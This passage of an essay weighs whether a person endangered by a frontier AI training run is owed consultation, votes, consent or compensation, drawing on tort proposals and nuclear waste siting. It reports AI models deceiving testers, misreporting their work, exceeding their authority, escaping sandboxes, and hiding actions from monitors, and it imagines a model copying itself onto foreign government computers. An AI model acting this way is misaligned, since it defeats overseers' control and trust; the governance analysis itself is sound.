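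Money compensates one person by giving her goods and services that others would otherwise have had. But if the company gave all 8 billion people $10,000 each, there would be no more food or housing to buy with it. Humanity as a whole can be better off only if the run produces something new. If forty years of life are worth $10 million, the extra month of life from the medicines is worth about $21,000, twice the price of the risk. The medicines could therefore compensate everyone who received them. If 30% of people could not afford them, the company would owe those people about $24 trillion.

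The value placed on a life also depends on income, because poorer people can't pay as much for safety. In 1995 a report for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change drew on studies that valued a life at $1.5 million in rich countries and $150,000 in the poorest. Delegates from developing countries protested. Such differences can reasonably be defended when people pay for their own protection, because a poor family that has to buy safety at American prices may have to give up food or schooling it needs more. But this argument doesn't apply to a risk that somebody else imposes. People exposed to such a risk aren't choosing between safety and schooling, and pricing their lives by income would only make it cheaper to endanger those who are poor.

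A uniform price is also odd, since $10,000 may be several years' income for one person and a few weeks' for another. The poorer person might gladly accept it, but she might also accept a dangerous job for low pay, and Hansson's worry about such jobs applies here too.

### Making companies pay for near misses

The law could also charge a company for the risk of catastrophe when it causes a smaller accident. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, points out that a company has no financial reason to care about harm it could never pay for. If its AI system killed a million people, compensation at $10 million each would total $10 trillion. A company worth $1 trillion would go bankrupt, and it would lose no more if the system killed a hundred million. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in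 disasters where compensation would not be feasible.

His first remedy is strict liability. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares frontier AI with dynamite and pet tigers, which are already subject to it. His second is punitive damages, which courts add to the victim's compensation, usually when the defendant acted recklessly or maliciously. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his summary of the proposal, he would drop that requirement. A company whose system caused a limited accident would also pay for the larger disaster it had risked.

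His *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for one victim's share of these damages:

*S* = *N* × (*C*P / *C*T) × (*E*P / *E*A)

*N* is the expected harm for which nobody could ever collect compensation. *C*P is the victim's loss, and *C*T is the total expected harm for which people can collect. *E*P measures how much the precautions that would have prevented the victim's injury would also have reduced the larger risk, and *E*A is the average of *E*P over all such injuries.

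Suppose a system had a 1 in 1 million chance of killing everyone. If we count only 8 billion lives, at $10 million each, *N* is $80 billion. If the system was also certain to cause $100 million of ordinary harm, a victim who lost $1 million would receive $800 million in punitive damages. If her injury was only half as closely connected with the danger as the average one, she would receive $400 million.

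The formula creates a problem if the accident was unlikely. Suppose the chance of that $100 million of harm was only 10%, so that *C*T, the expected amount, is $10 million. The company then owes $800 billion if the accident happens and nothing if it doesn't, an average of $80 billion. Few companies could pay $800 billion. Weil suggests that juries could estimate *C*T from the harm the system has actually done. That would cut the bill to $80 billion, but the company would then expect to pay only $8 billion for a risk that he prices at $80 billion.

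Weil accepts that his scheme works poorly if companies expect few warning accidents. In an article for the Institute for Law & AI, he says that liability can't make a leading company pay for the harm it does by pushing its rivals to hurry. One reader of his summary feared that companies would learn to prevent small accidents without reducing the risk of large ones. Weil agrees that this could happen, and wants juries to give heavy weight to *E*P so that companies gain little from doing so.

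Trout (2024) raises other objections in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*. The scheme may violate the constitutional guarantee of due process, juries would be guessing at the figures, and companies might benefit more from spending on good lawyers than on safety. Trout proposes instead that the government charge a fee for each training run. It would set the fee by surveying experts, and reward answers that turn out to be more common than other respondents predicted. In theory, an expert who expects most of the others to answer honestly then does best by answering honestly too.

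The advantage of a fee is that the company pays before the run, whether or not anything goes wrong. The fee also has to reflect the danger. Trout points out that the government's fees for covering nuclear plants depended on their power output, which gave operators no reason to run a plant more carefully once they had built it. But the woman would receive nothing under either plan, because Weil's punitive damages go to people injured in the smaller accident, and Trout would spend the fees on safety research and other public programmes.

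### AI liability and insurance in 2026

Weil was still presenting his framework as a proposal in February 2026, in a talk advertised by Harvard College (2026). American victims generally must sue under ordinary state law and prove that a developer failed to take reasonable care. Weil notes that courts don't count refraining from building a system as a reasonable precaution, so the woman could not win by arguing that the company should have cancelled the run.

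The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. People injured by a defective AI system will not have to prove negligence, but the directive provides no compensation for people who have only been endangered.

Legal scholars disagree about how much to expect from liability. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see it as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, wants liability to be the main tool because it makes developers bear the costs they impose on others.

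Weil would also require developers to carry more liability insurance as the dangerous capabilities of their systems increase. A company could train a model only if an insurer agreed to cover it, which would in effect give the insurer a veto. But the insurer would use that veto to avoid its own potential losses, which stop at the policy limit.

Insurers have been moving away from covering AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard clauses for excluding generative AI from general business policies. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, doubts that the market will cover catastrophic AI risks unless governments intervene. He proposes requiring developers to insure against those risks alone, through a single specialised insurer that they would ideally own jointly. Joint ownership would give each developer a financial reason to monitor the others. He would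 not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer it owns alone. Trout works for a company that insures AI, which would give him an interest in the answer, although he says it did not fund the research.

### Whether payment is a form of say

Compensation can change the company's decision without giving the woman a say in it. If the company had to pay $80 trillion before starting the run, it would cancel. A tax of $80 trillion would have the same effect, and a tax gives her no say. That influence belongs to whoever sets the price. She would share it only if she could vote on the price or challenge it before an independent body, and those rights are separate from a claim to money.

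A defender of payment could answer that paying her respects her judgement in a way that a vote might not. She can spend the money on what she values, including her own safety, without first persuading 4 billion other people. This is a real advantage when the risk is small and the loss replaceable, and money may be all that someone living near a noisy airport wants. The advantage is much weaker if she would have refused the money, because the run goes ahead either way.

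Besides winning compensation, people who sue a company may force it to hand over internal documents, and the facts that emerge may persuade a legislature to act. But a settlement can also stop people from pursuing their claims. The people of Bikini, an atoll in the Marshall Islands, had no part in the decision to test weapons there. A tribunal awarded them $563 million, but a settlement barred them from the American courts.

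## How the forms combine: siting nuclear waste

The people of Bikini had a claim to money but few other powers to enforce it with. Governments looking for somewhere to bury nuclear waste have tried consultation, votes, vetoes, contestation and compensation, often several at once. Spent reactor fuel stays hazardous for so long that engineers have to isolate it for up to 1 million years.

### Nevada's objection

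The United States set out its procedure in the Nuclear Waste Policy Act, which Congress passed in 1982:

1. The Department of Energy studies possible sites and holds public hearings near the one it may recommend.
2. If the President accepts the department's choice, he recommends it to Congress.
3. The host state's governor or legislature may object within 60 days.
4. The objection stands unless a resolution approving the site becomes law. As Beth (2002), in *Nuclear Waste Repository Siting*, explains, Congress has 90 days of continuous session to pass it.
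5. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission decides whether to license the repository.

In 1987, before the Department of Energy had finished comparing sites, Congress told it to study only Yucca Mountain, about 100 miles from Las Vegas. Nevada had two of the 435 House members and two of the 100 senators.

Congress also offered Nevada a deal, which the state never signed. The U.S. Code's *Content of agreements* (2021) sets out the terms. Nevada would have received $10 million a year until the first fuel arrived, or about $8 for each of its 1.2 million people, and $20 million a year after that. It would also have chosen two of the seven members of a review panel that could only give advice. In return for this compensation and consultation, it would have given up its veto. It could have left the agreement only if the department disqualified the site or concluded that the Commission could not license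 it within a reasonable time, and no court could have reviewed those decisions.

Nevada went to court instead. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Nevada v. Watkins*, the judges found that the 1987 law did not violate the state's constitutional rights, partly because Nevada could not show that the political process behind the law was defective, and being heavily outvoted did not count as a defect.

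President George W. Bush recommended the site in February 2002, and Governor Kenny Guinn objected on 8 April. The House voted 306 to 117 to override him. The Senate voted 60 to 39 to take up the resolution, then passed it without a recorded vote. Bush signed it on 23 July, 106 days after Guinn's objection. If the override had required two thirds of each chamber, as it does for a presidential veto, the House would have had enough votes but the Senate would not.

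Nevada did better with its right to contest. In 2004 a federal appeals court upheld the choice of site but struck down a safety standard that covered only the first 10,000 years. The government replaced it with one that covered 1 million years.

The Department of Energy applied for a licence in 2008, but the Obama administration then halted the project, citing Nevada's opposition. By then Harry Reid of Nevada was Senate majority leader. Congress has provided no new money for the repository since fiscal year 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026). In 2013 a court ordered the Commission to resume its review, and its staff concluded that the repository would meet the safety standards. In three consecutive years, the first Trump administration asked for money to revive the project, and Congress refused.

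Yucca Mountain is still the only site the law allows. In January 2026 the Department of Energy invited states to volunteer for nuclear campuses that could include waste disposal. It received 28 applications from 26 states, according to the Pahrump Valley Times' *‘Yucca Mountain is dead’*. In July it named Idaho, Louisiana, Oklahoma, Tennessee and Utah as the leading contenders. A week later Nevada's senators proposed to rule out Yucca Mountain permanently, as Portuondo (2026) reported in *Nevada senators re-up Yucca Mountain repeal*.

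Nevada's right to object was slightly more than consultation, because its objection would have stood if Congress had done nothing. But the other 49 states could override it in Congress, and most of them had a reason to want the waste in Nevada. A veto like this is weakest when everyone who can override it gains from the project. Control of the federal budget eventually stopped Yucca Mountain, and Nevada had influence over the budget partly because one of its senators happened to be powerful.

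Texas and New Mexico have no formal veto, but they have so far kept two private waste storage sites from going ahead. The Commission licensed the sites over both states' objections. In June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that Texas could not challenge its site's licence in court because it had not been a party to the licensing proceeding. Even so, the Congressional Research Service reports that neither developer plans to go ahead while the states object.

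### Places that could refuse

Finland's Nuclear Energy Act of 1987 gives the host municipality a veto that the government cannot override. Posiva, which is owned by two Finnish power companies, investigated four sites for a repository and chose Olkiluoto, an island in the municipality of Eurajoki. Parliament approved the choice in 2001 by 159 votes to 3. Posiva has since built the repository, and in 2024 it began trial runs without spent fuel, which puts Finland ahead of every other country.

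Swedish municipalities also have a veto, but the government can override it if a repository is important to the nation and there is no better site. Legally, the veto is closer to Nevada's than to Eurajoki's. In practice, the nuclear industry's waste company, SKB, gave up on two northern municipalities after their residents voted no. In 2009 it agreed to invest up to 2 billion kronor in its two remaining candidates, Oskarshamn and Östhammar, with three quarters going to whichever did *not* get the repository. It then chose Östhammar. The government approved the repository in 2022, and construction began in January 2025.

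Canada began its search in 2010 and promised to build only where it found "informed and willing" hosts. According to World Nuclear News' *Canada selects location for used nuclear fuel repository*, 22 communities expressed interest, and by 2019 two areas of Ontario were left. In November 2024 the Nuclear Waste Management Organization chose the township of Ignace and Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation as hosts, though Wabigoon Lake had agreed only to go on to the next phase. Sarnia News Today's *NWMO selects Ignace and Wabigoon Lake as hosts for repository* (2024) reports that at the other site, the municipality of South Bruce had narrowly voted yes, but Saugeen Ojibway Nation had not decided. Regulators still have to approve the project, and construction would start in the 2030s.

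The table shows how places with a power to refuse have used it, including the Swiss canton of Nidwalden.

| Place | Reactors there already? | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Storuman, Sweden | No | No: 71% of voters against, 1995 |
| Malå, Sweden | No | No: 54% of voters against, 1997 |
| Östhammar, Sweden | Yes | Yes: council vote of 38 to 7, 2020 |
| Eurajoki, Finland | Yes | Yes: council vote of 20 to 7, 2000 |
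| Nidwalden, Switzerland | No | No: 52.5% of voters against in 1995 and 57.5% in 2002 |
| South Bruce, Canada | No, but a large plant is nearby | Yes: narrow referendum, October 2024 |
| Ignace, Canada | No | Yes: township's decision, July 2024 |

All the places that agreed except Ignace already had reactors in or near them. Their residents had jobs in the industry, and the spent fuel was often already in storage a few miles away, so a repository might make them safer. Finns and Swedes also tend to trust their governments more than Americans do, and Nevadans had a particular reason to distrust theirs, because it had tested nuclear weapons in their state. The veto may have helped bring about agreement in Eurajoki and Östhammar, but we can't separate its effect from the effects of jobs and trust in these cases.

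### The Swiss survey

In the early 1990s Switzerland was looking for a place to bury low- and intermediate-level nuclear waste, and one candidate was the Wellenberg, a mountain in Nidwalden. *The Cost of Price Incentives* (Frey and Oberholzer-Gee, 1997) reports a survey of 305 people who lived near possible sites. Interviewers asked them whether they would permit a repository in their community, and 50.8% said yes. When the interviewers repeated the question but added that parliament had decided to compensate all the residents, only 24.6% said yes.

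The offers ranged from about $2,200 to $6,500 per person per year, and the amount made no difference. When people refused, the interviewers raised the offer, in some cases to $8,700, but only one person then accepted. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013) recounts a second survey, of 206 residents, in which acceptance fell from 41.0% to 27.4%.

Frey and Oberholzer-Gee think money crowded out people's sense of civic duty. In 1970 the British social researcher Richard Titmuss had made a similar claim about paying blood donors. Someone who would accept a repository because the country needs one may feel that taking money for it would be taking a bribe.

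But people may also treat the money as information about the risk. Bolle discusses a model by the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole in which a higher price is a sign that the thing on offer is worse. A resident might reasonably conclude that nobody would pay her $6,500 a year to live near something harmless. When Frey and Oberholzer-Gee asked about this, only 6% of respondents connected the size of the payment with the size of the risk. That is fairly good evidence against this explanation, though people don't always know why they have changed their minds.

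Other residents may have refused because they were hoping for more money. Someone who hoped for $50,000 would have refused $8,700 too, so the higher offers don't rule this out. It's also possible that residents first said yes because their answer had no consequences, and that the offer made the repository seem real to people who had agreed to it as an abstract idea.

The later votes at the Wellenberg are a better test, because they had consequences. In May 1994 the waste cooperative signed an agreement with the canton and with Wolfenschiessen, the village where it wanted to build. According to Berclaz, Bernhard and colleagues (2024), in *Ausgewählte Beiträge zur Schweizer Politik*, the village would receive 3.5 million Swiss francs a year for forty years, and the canton's electricity company would get free power worth about the same. The village had about 2,000 people, so its payment came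 to roughly 1,750 francs per person per year. *Swiss underground L/ILW repository at Wellenberg* records that in June 1994 the villagers agreed, with 63% in favour, to host the company that would build and run the repository.

So an offer of money does not always turn people against a repository. The villagers had helped negotiate their offer, and it was made to the village rather than to each resident, so the money could pay for schools and lower taxes. Either difference could explain why they did not treat it as a bribe. The industry had also been given another year to persuade them.

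But the project needed a mining concession, which only the voters of the whole canton could grant, and in 1995 they narrowly refused it. A study suggested that fewer people would have voted no if the ballot had separated exploring the mountain from building the repository. The authorities therefore held a second vote in 2002 on an exploratory tunnel alone. A larger majority voted no, and the cooperative abandoned the site.

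The canton's veto had worked, but it was not secure. In 1996 the federal government promised to redivide powers so that cantons could not keep blocking such projects. A law that took effect in 2005 removed the cantons' veto, and citizens can now demand a national referendum instead. Nevada's veto had the same weakness, because in both countries the national majority could abolish the local veto.

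### Consent, payment and their order

A town has less reason to refuse a repository study if it can withdraw later. Suppose it sees a 60% chance that the repository would leave it 10 units better off and a 40% chance that it would leave it 20 units worse off. If agreeing to the study commits the town to the repository, its expected loss is 2, so it should refuse. If it can withdraw after seeing bad findings, its expected gain is 6, minus any losses from the study itself. This may be why so many Canadian communities were willing to begin the process.

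Having more candidates also makes it more likely that one will agree. If each of 22 communities has only a 10% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the chance that at least one agrees is 90%. Congress gave up this advantage when it dropped every site but Yucca Mountain. Canada's success therefore doesn't show that the power to refuse makes any particular place more likely to agree, and Storuman, Malå and Nidwalden all refused when they had that power.

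The order of consent and payment seems to matter mainly because it affects what the money is for. Nevada had to give up its right to object before it received anything, so it was being paid not to object. Wolfenschiessen negotiated first and voted once it knew the terms. In Sweden, the town that was not chosen for the repository received more than the town that was, so the money could hardly look like a price for saying yes. However, the American offer was also far smaller per person than the Swiss one, and Nevadans may have objected so strongly that no order would have helped. In surveys from the late 1980s, offering them tax rebates of up to $5,000 a year did little to increase support for Yucca Mountain.

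It also matters who gives consent. The village of Wolfenschiessen accepted a waste repository, but its canton rejected it. Commissioners in Nye County, which contains Yucca Mountain, have often supported continuing the licence review, while the state has fought it. The American Nuclear Society describes a plan to store spent fuel on the Goshute reservation in Utah, which opponents elsewhere in the state helped to defeat. The people closest to a site often get most of the money and jobs, while their neighbours get some of the risk and little else. The training run has the same pattern on a larger scale, with the company's home country in the place of the village and the woman's country in the place of its neighbours.

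A higher authority can also volunteer people without their knowledge. In 2026 West Virginia offered the Department of Energy a quarry near Harpers Ferry. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *America's Nuclear Waste Impasse*, residents and local officials learned of the offer only after the state had submitted the proposal. They protested, and the governor withdrew it. The woman might likewise learn only afterwards that her government had consented to the training run.

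### One willing place

A country needs only one community to accept its waste, so each extra candidate improves its chances of finding a site. If the training run needed every state's consent, agreement would become less likely as the number of states grew. Moving the run to a more willing state would not help, because the danger would be the same wherever it took place.

The small size of a host community also makes compensation easier. Millions of electricity customers can pay a village of 2,000 people generously at little cost to each customer. The risk of the run can't be compensated this way because it falls on all of humanity, and there is nobody outside humanity to pay.

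Governments looking for a waste site can usually take their time. American power plants were storing about 99,000 tonnes of spent fuel in May 2026, and they add about 2,200 tonnes a year. Delay is expensive, because the federal government missed its 1998 deadline for collecting the fuel and had paid utilities $8.6 billion in damages as of a Congressional Research Service (2020) report. But the fuel is in pools and steel casks, and another decade of argument is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Canada was able to spend 14 years looking for willing hosts, while an AI company with a rival close behind it may say that it can't wait even a few months.

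In one respect, the woman has a better case for refusing than a town does. The waste already exists, so a town that refuses it leaves it near somebody else, whereas a training run that nobody starts endangers no one.

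## What each theory requires for one frontier AI decision

Refusing the training run protects the woman only if she does so before it starts. If the run succeeds, the company will also have to decide whether to release the model in other countries and whether to keep it running after a serious incident. Both the danger and the ways she can have a say change from one decision to the next.

### Starting, releasing and continuing

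Suppose the 1 in 1,000 is the chance that the model has a fatal flaw that nobody can detect. If the company carries out all its plans, a flawed model will eventually kill everyone, with a 50% chance of doing so during training and testing, 25% soon after release abroad, and 25% later. Starting the run therefore creates an immediate danger of 1 in 2,000, and each later stage adds about 1 in 4,000.

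Before the run starts, all five forms are possible in principle. The company could consult people within weeks. Its government could forbid the run, and other governments could veto it if a treaty gave them that power. A court could hear a challenge, though perhaps not from a foreigner. A worldwide vote would need an electorate that nobody has set up. The company could also pay people for the risk in advance.

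Half the danger has already passed by the time the model is released, so a vote or veto at that point can't affect it. The woman's government can now keep the model off its own market, as the European Commission can in the EU, but that would not stop a flawed model sold in a neighbouring country from killing her. If the company has customers and property in her country, local courts can also make it pay for ordinary harm.

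A year after release, the model breaks into another country's government computers and copies itself there. If a model with the fatal flaw is 100 times as likely to do this as one without it, the chance that the model will kill everyone rises from 1 in 4,000 to about 1 in 41.

People who voted for the run, or consented to it, accepted a risk of 1 in 1,000. They might well refuse one 24 times as large, so their earlier answer shouldn't settle the new question. Anyone who challenges the company now has better evidence, because she can point to a specific failure. But a worldwide vote might take months, and a model that was still running could kill everyone before the vote ended. A vote would help only if somebody had the power to make the company switch the model off first. If copies have spread too far for anyone to delete them, it is too late for consultation, a vote, a veto or contestation,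 but not for compensating the victims of the break-in.

### Six verdicts

The table assumes that the medicines reach everyone and add a month to each life.

| | Starting the run | Releasing the model abroad | Continuing after the incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal vote for all affected | Only if a majority of the world approves | Only after another worldwide vote | Stop, then vote on the new odds |
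| Consideration and consultation for outsiders | The deciders may go ahead after hearing outsiders and weighing their interests | The same, though each government controls its own market | Hear outsiders again; a fair weighing would stop the model |
| Justifiability to each person | Allowed, if others can examine the company's reasons | Allowed on the same terms | Forbidden |
| Non-domination | Forbidden until an independent body can stop the run | Forbidden unless people abroad can use that body too | Suspend the model until the body has ruled |
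| Individual consent | Forbidden, because somebody will refuse | Forbidden, even if every customer agrees | Forbidden |
| Liability | Allowed, if the company pays for the risk beforehand | Allowed, if it can also pay for ordinary harm | Allowed, if it pays the victims and pays for the new risk |

Goodin's argument leads to the worldwide vote, but he thinks such votes are impossible in practice. The consultation row follows Miller and gives the deciders more freedom than any other row except liability.

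The verdict on justifiability is closer than it looks. A month of life outweighs a 1 in 1,000 risk for nearly everyone, but a baby with 85 years ahead of her would lose about 31 days of life expectancy and gain about 30. A contractualist could answer that a net loss of less than a day is too small to justify depriving everyone else of the medicines. That answer fails after the incident, when the risk is 1 in 41. The woman would then lose about a year of life expectancy to gain a month at most, and even the 80-year-old with nine years left would lose about 80 days.

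The verdicts are therefore closest after the incident, when nearly all require the company to switch the model off, at least temporarily. Liability is the exception if it applies only after harm, because the company could then pay the owners of the computers and keep the model running. If the company had to pay for the new risk beforehand, at $10 million per life, it would owe about 16 years of world output. Defenders of every theory except liability could also agree that the company may not start the run in private based on its own estimate.

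Each disagreement comes from a different premise. Those who favour a vote think that a grave enough stake entitles a person to help decide, while Miller thinks it usually entitles her only to fair treatment by whoever decides. If the woman is like a patient waiting for a liver, she should get a hearing and published criteria. Contractualists think whether the run is permissible depends on what she could reasonably refuse, while believers in individual consent think it depends on what she does refuse.

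A republican can accept that the run is a good bet for every person alive and still object to it, because the company could just as easily have chosen a bad one. A contractualist who looks only at prospects thinks the company's unused power to choose a bad bet gives nobody a complaint. People will accept the worldwide vote if they think an outvoted minority has had its due, but not if they think only a person's own agreement can authorise a risk to her life. Defenders of liability must assume that a company may take what belongs to someone else if it pays a price that a third party sets, and all these people could reject that premise.

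### Different odds and different beneficiaries

Changing the risk shows which verdicts depend on its size.

| Chance that everyone dies | Expected deaths | The woman's expected loss | Price at $10 million per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 800 million | 4 years | $8,000 trillion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | About 2 weeks | $80 trillion |
| 1 in 10 million | 800 | About 2 minutes | $8 billion |

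At a risk of 1 in 10, contractualists would forbid the run outright, since nobody could justify taking four years from the woman to give her a month. Liability would in effect rule it out, because the price is about 67 years of world output. But a majority could still vote for the run, and a government could approve it after a faultless hearing. Anyone who thinks the run would be wrong even if a majority voted for it must believe there is some limit on what voters may decide.

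If the risk were 1 in 10 million, the company could afford to pay, and the run would be easy to justify to each person. The equal vote and strict consent now look too demanding, because the run still puts everyone's life at stake, so everyone would have a vote and any one person could refuse. A threshold like the ones Hansson reports would exempt the run, but it would have to apply to the combined risk of all such runs, because 1,000 of them would create a total risk of about 1 in 10,000. Republicans would still want a check on the company, though a light one might be enough.

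Now suppose the risk is 1 in 1,000 but only the developer's country, with 4% of the world's people, gets the medicines. The woman loses two weeks of life expectancy and gets nothing in return, so she can reasonably reject the run. If people vote according to their own prospects, the world rejects it by 96 to 4, while a vote in the developer's country alone would approve it. Under a rule of consultation, the government would find it hard to explain why its citizens' month of life outweighs the danger to everyone else, but it would also be the one judging the explanation.

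In this version, the company couldn't pay the compensation it owed. It would owe the other 96% about $77 trillion, but the medicines would be worth only about $7 trillion to the people who received them. If the risk were 1 in 10 million, the company would owe the 96% less than $8 billion and could easily pay. The verdict under individual consent is the same as before, because it doesn't depend on who benefits. Republicans would also object on the same grounds as before, since sharing the medicines doesn't give anyone control over the company.

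### The decisions of 2026

The companies and officials who made the real decisions of 2026 had no agreed odds, but three of those decisions correspond roughly to starting, releasing and continuing.

On 30 November, Anthropic said it was delaying the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks, to improve its security and the model's alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches human intentions). According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Dario Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay, and the company would extend it if it was not satisfied by January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the dates or decide when the work is good enough. It adds that Anthropic had already told investors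 about a delay in October, before its shares went on sale.

The delay may also achieve little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. He thinks the model he used slightly underestimates the delay. He expects more from another promise, to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successor. He estimates that keeping this promise throughout the period of rapid progress would push back the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

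OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, a month before its planned debut. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in OpenAI's own tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to exceed its authority. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* calls this a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds, and notes that the model did worse in two safety evaluations that the original report did not name. The decision spared the public any danger from release, but it came too late to affect any danger from training, and it rested on tests that outsiders could not examine.

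OpenAI also had to decide whether to continue training after an incident. In September one of its research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and the company paused training of its most capable models. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted systems. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, some reached the live internet through flaws that OpenAI then fixed. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days.

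The public learned of this on 23 October, three weeks after training had resumed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a review earlier in the year by two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. Under a rule of non-domination, training would have stayed suspended until an independent body was satisfied, which the evaluators had no power to require.

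All three decisions were cautious, but the companies decided when to be cautious and when to stop being cautious, and republicans object to that power. The 80-year-old also has a complaint, because nobody asked her about the delays.

### The White House accord

The government's main response left those decisions with the companies. On 29 September President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for advanced AI. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of it. Each company promised four layers of control:

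- It will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
- An internal team will check that the monitoring works and that somebody fixes any problems.
- An independent auditor or evaluator will check the same things from outside.
- An independent committee of the board will receive everyone's reports.

The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out. It also doesn't provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The signatories wrote that the controls would give the public confidence, but the accord gives the public no claim, in Hohfeld's sense, to see an auditor's report or have anyone act on it. An auditor who found a serious fault would report it to the company's own directors.

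The public could still try to influence the companies from outside. People could sign the Statement on Superintelligence or join the March Against AI Extinction in London, reported by Common Dreams. American adults could vote in November. Australia's parliamentary inquiry questioned OpenAI but could not order it to stop anything. The public also had difficulty discussing the rules. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, Nolan (2026) reported in August that the US government had met the leading developers to end confusion over how it would regulate frontier models, but was not publishing its rulebook.

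The accord has gained deadlines since October. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Their board committees "will aim to" review compliance by the same January date. A new federal task force is due to report on the risks and benefits of AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says that the task force will work with consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as companies. This is a form of consultation, but about general policy rather than any particular run. The task force is also considering how existing liability law applies to AI companies.

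Proposals have changed more than actual powers. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei argued that the government should be able to block a model's release or a company's internal training, under a well-defined procedure, if the risk to the public is unacceptable. He also wants Congress to impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help improve its successors. Lifland supports the power to block and thinks it better than trusting companies to weigh the public's interests against their own, though he expects disputes over every use of it. The power would give the American government a veto over two decisions that the company has so far made alone. The woman would gain a say only if the procedure let foreigners take part.

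Amodei would keep liability too, but says it is not enough by itself. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi agrees, and doubts that audits will have much effect unless someone can act on them. He also says companies have not given outside evaluators all the access they promised.

### If a rival would go ahead anyway

Amodei (2026) nonetheless opposes a pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The same objection applies to giving people any say that could stop one developer. If a less careful company takes its place, the woman may be in more danger than before.

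Whether the company's run makes her safer depends on how it changes what the rival does. Suppose that a rival's run would have a 3 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone, and that the rival has a 50% chance of going ahead if the company cancels. Cancelling then leaves her with a risk of 1.5 in 1,000, which is higher than the 1 in 1,000 risk from the company's own run. But if the rival is just as likely to go ahead after the company's run, her total risk is about 2.5 in 1,000. The company makes her safer only if its run cuts the rival's chance of going ahead from 50% to below about 17%. The run could easily raise that chance instead, by prompting the rival to hurry.

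Lifland would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing. thezvi asks Amodei whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every developer joined it. If he would, his real objection to pausing is rivalry. If not, he must be relying on the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely. People exposed to the risk could dispute both without knowing anything about China.

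The objection from rivalry is fairly weak against a quick consultation. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, yet he has accepted a delay of at least six weeks. He can hardly say that rivalry rules out a hearing of that length, though it might rule out a year-long one. The company would also have to tell people what it knew about its rivals, and some of that might be secret.

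Under a right to contest, the company must support the objection. An independent body could require evidence that the run would lower the total danger, which is better than letting the company judge that for itself. The body might still be unable to stop the rival, and would have to consider that before suspending the run.

A vote or a veto that covers only one developer is more vulnerable. Voters in one country may be choosing between two dangers when only one is on the ballot, and a government that vetoes a careful company's run may make it easier for a reckless company to go ahead. Either could work if it covered every developer, but that would require an enforceable agreement. Individual consent gives no more guidance here than in Hansson's gas leak example, since the woman has accepted neither run.

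A fee for each training run has a similar weakness if only one country charges it, because companies elsewhere don't pay. Charging foreign developers that sell in a large market would reach some of them, but it would leave the same gaps as Europe's power over sales.

The objection is much weaker after the incident. By then the company's own model has a 1 in 41 chance of killing everyone, eight times the risk from the rival's run. Even if keeping the model running were certain to stop the rival, the woman would be safer if the company switched it off.
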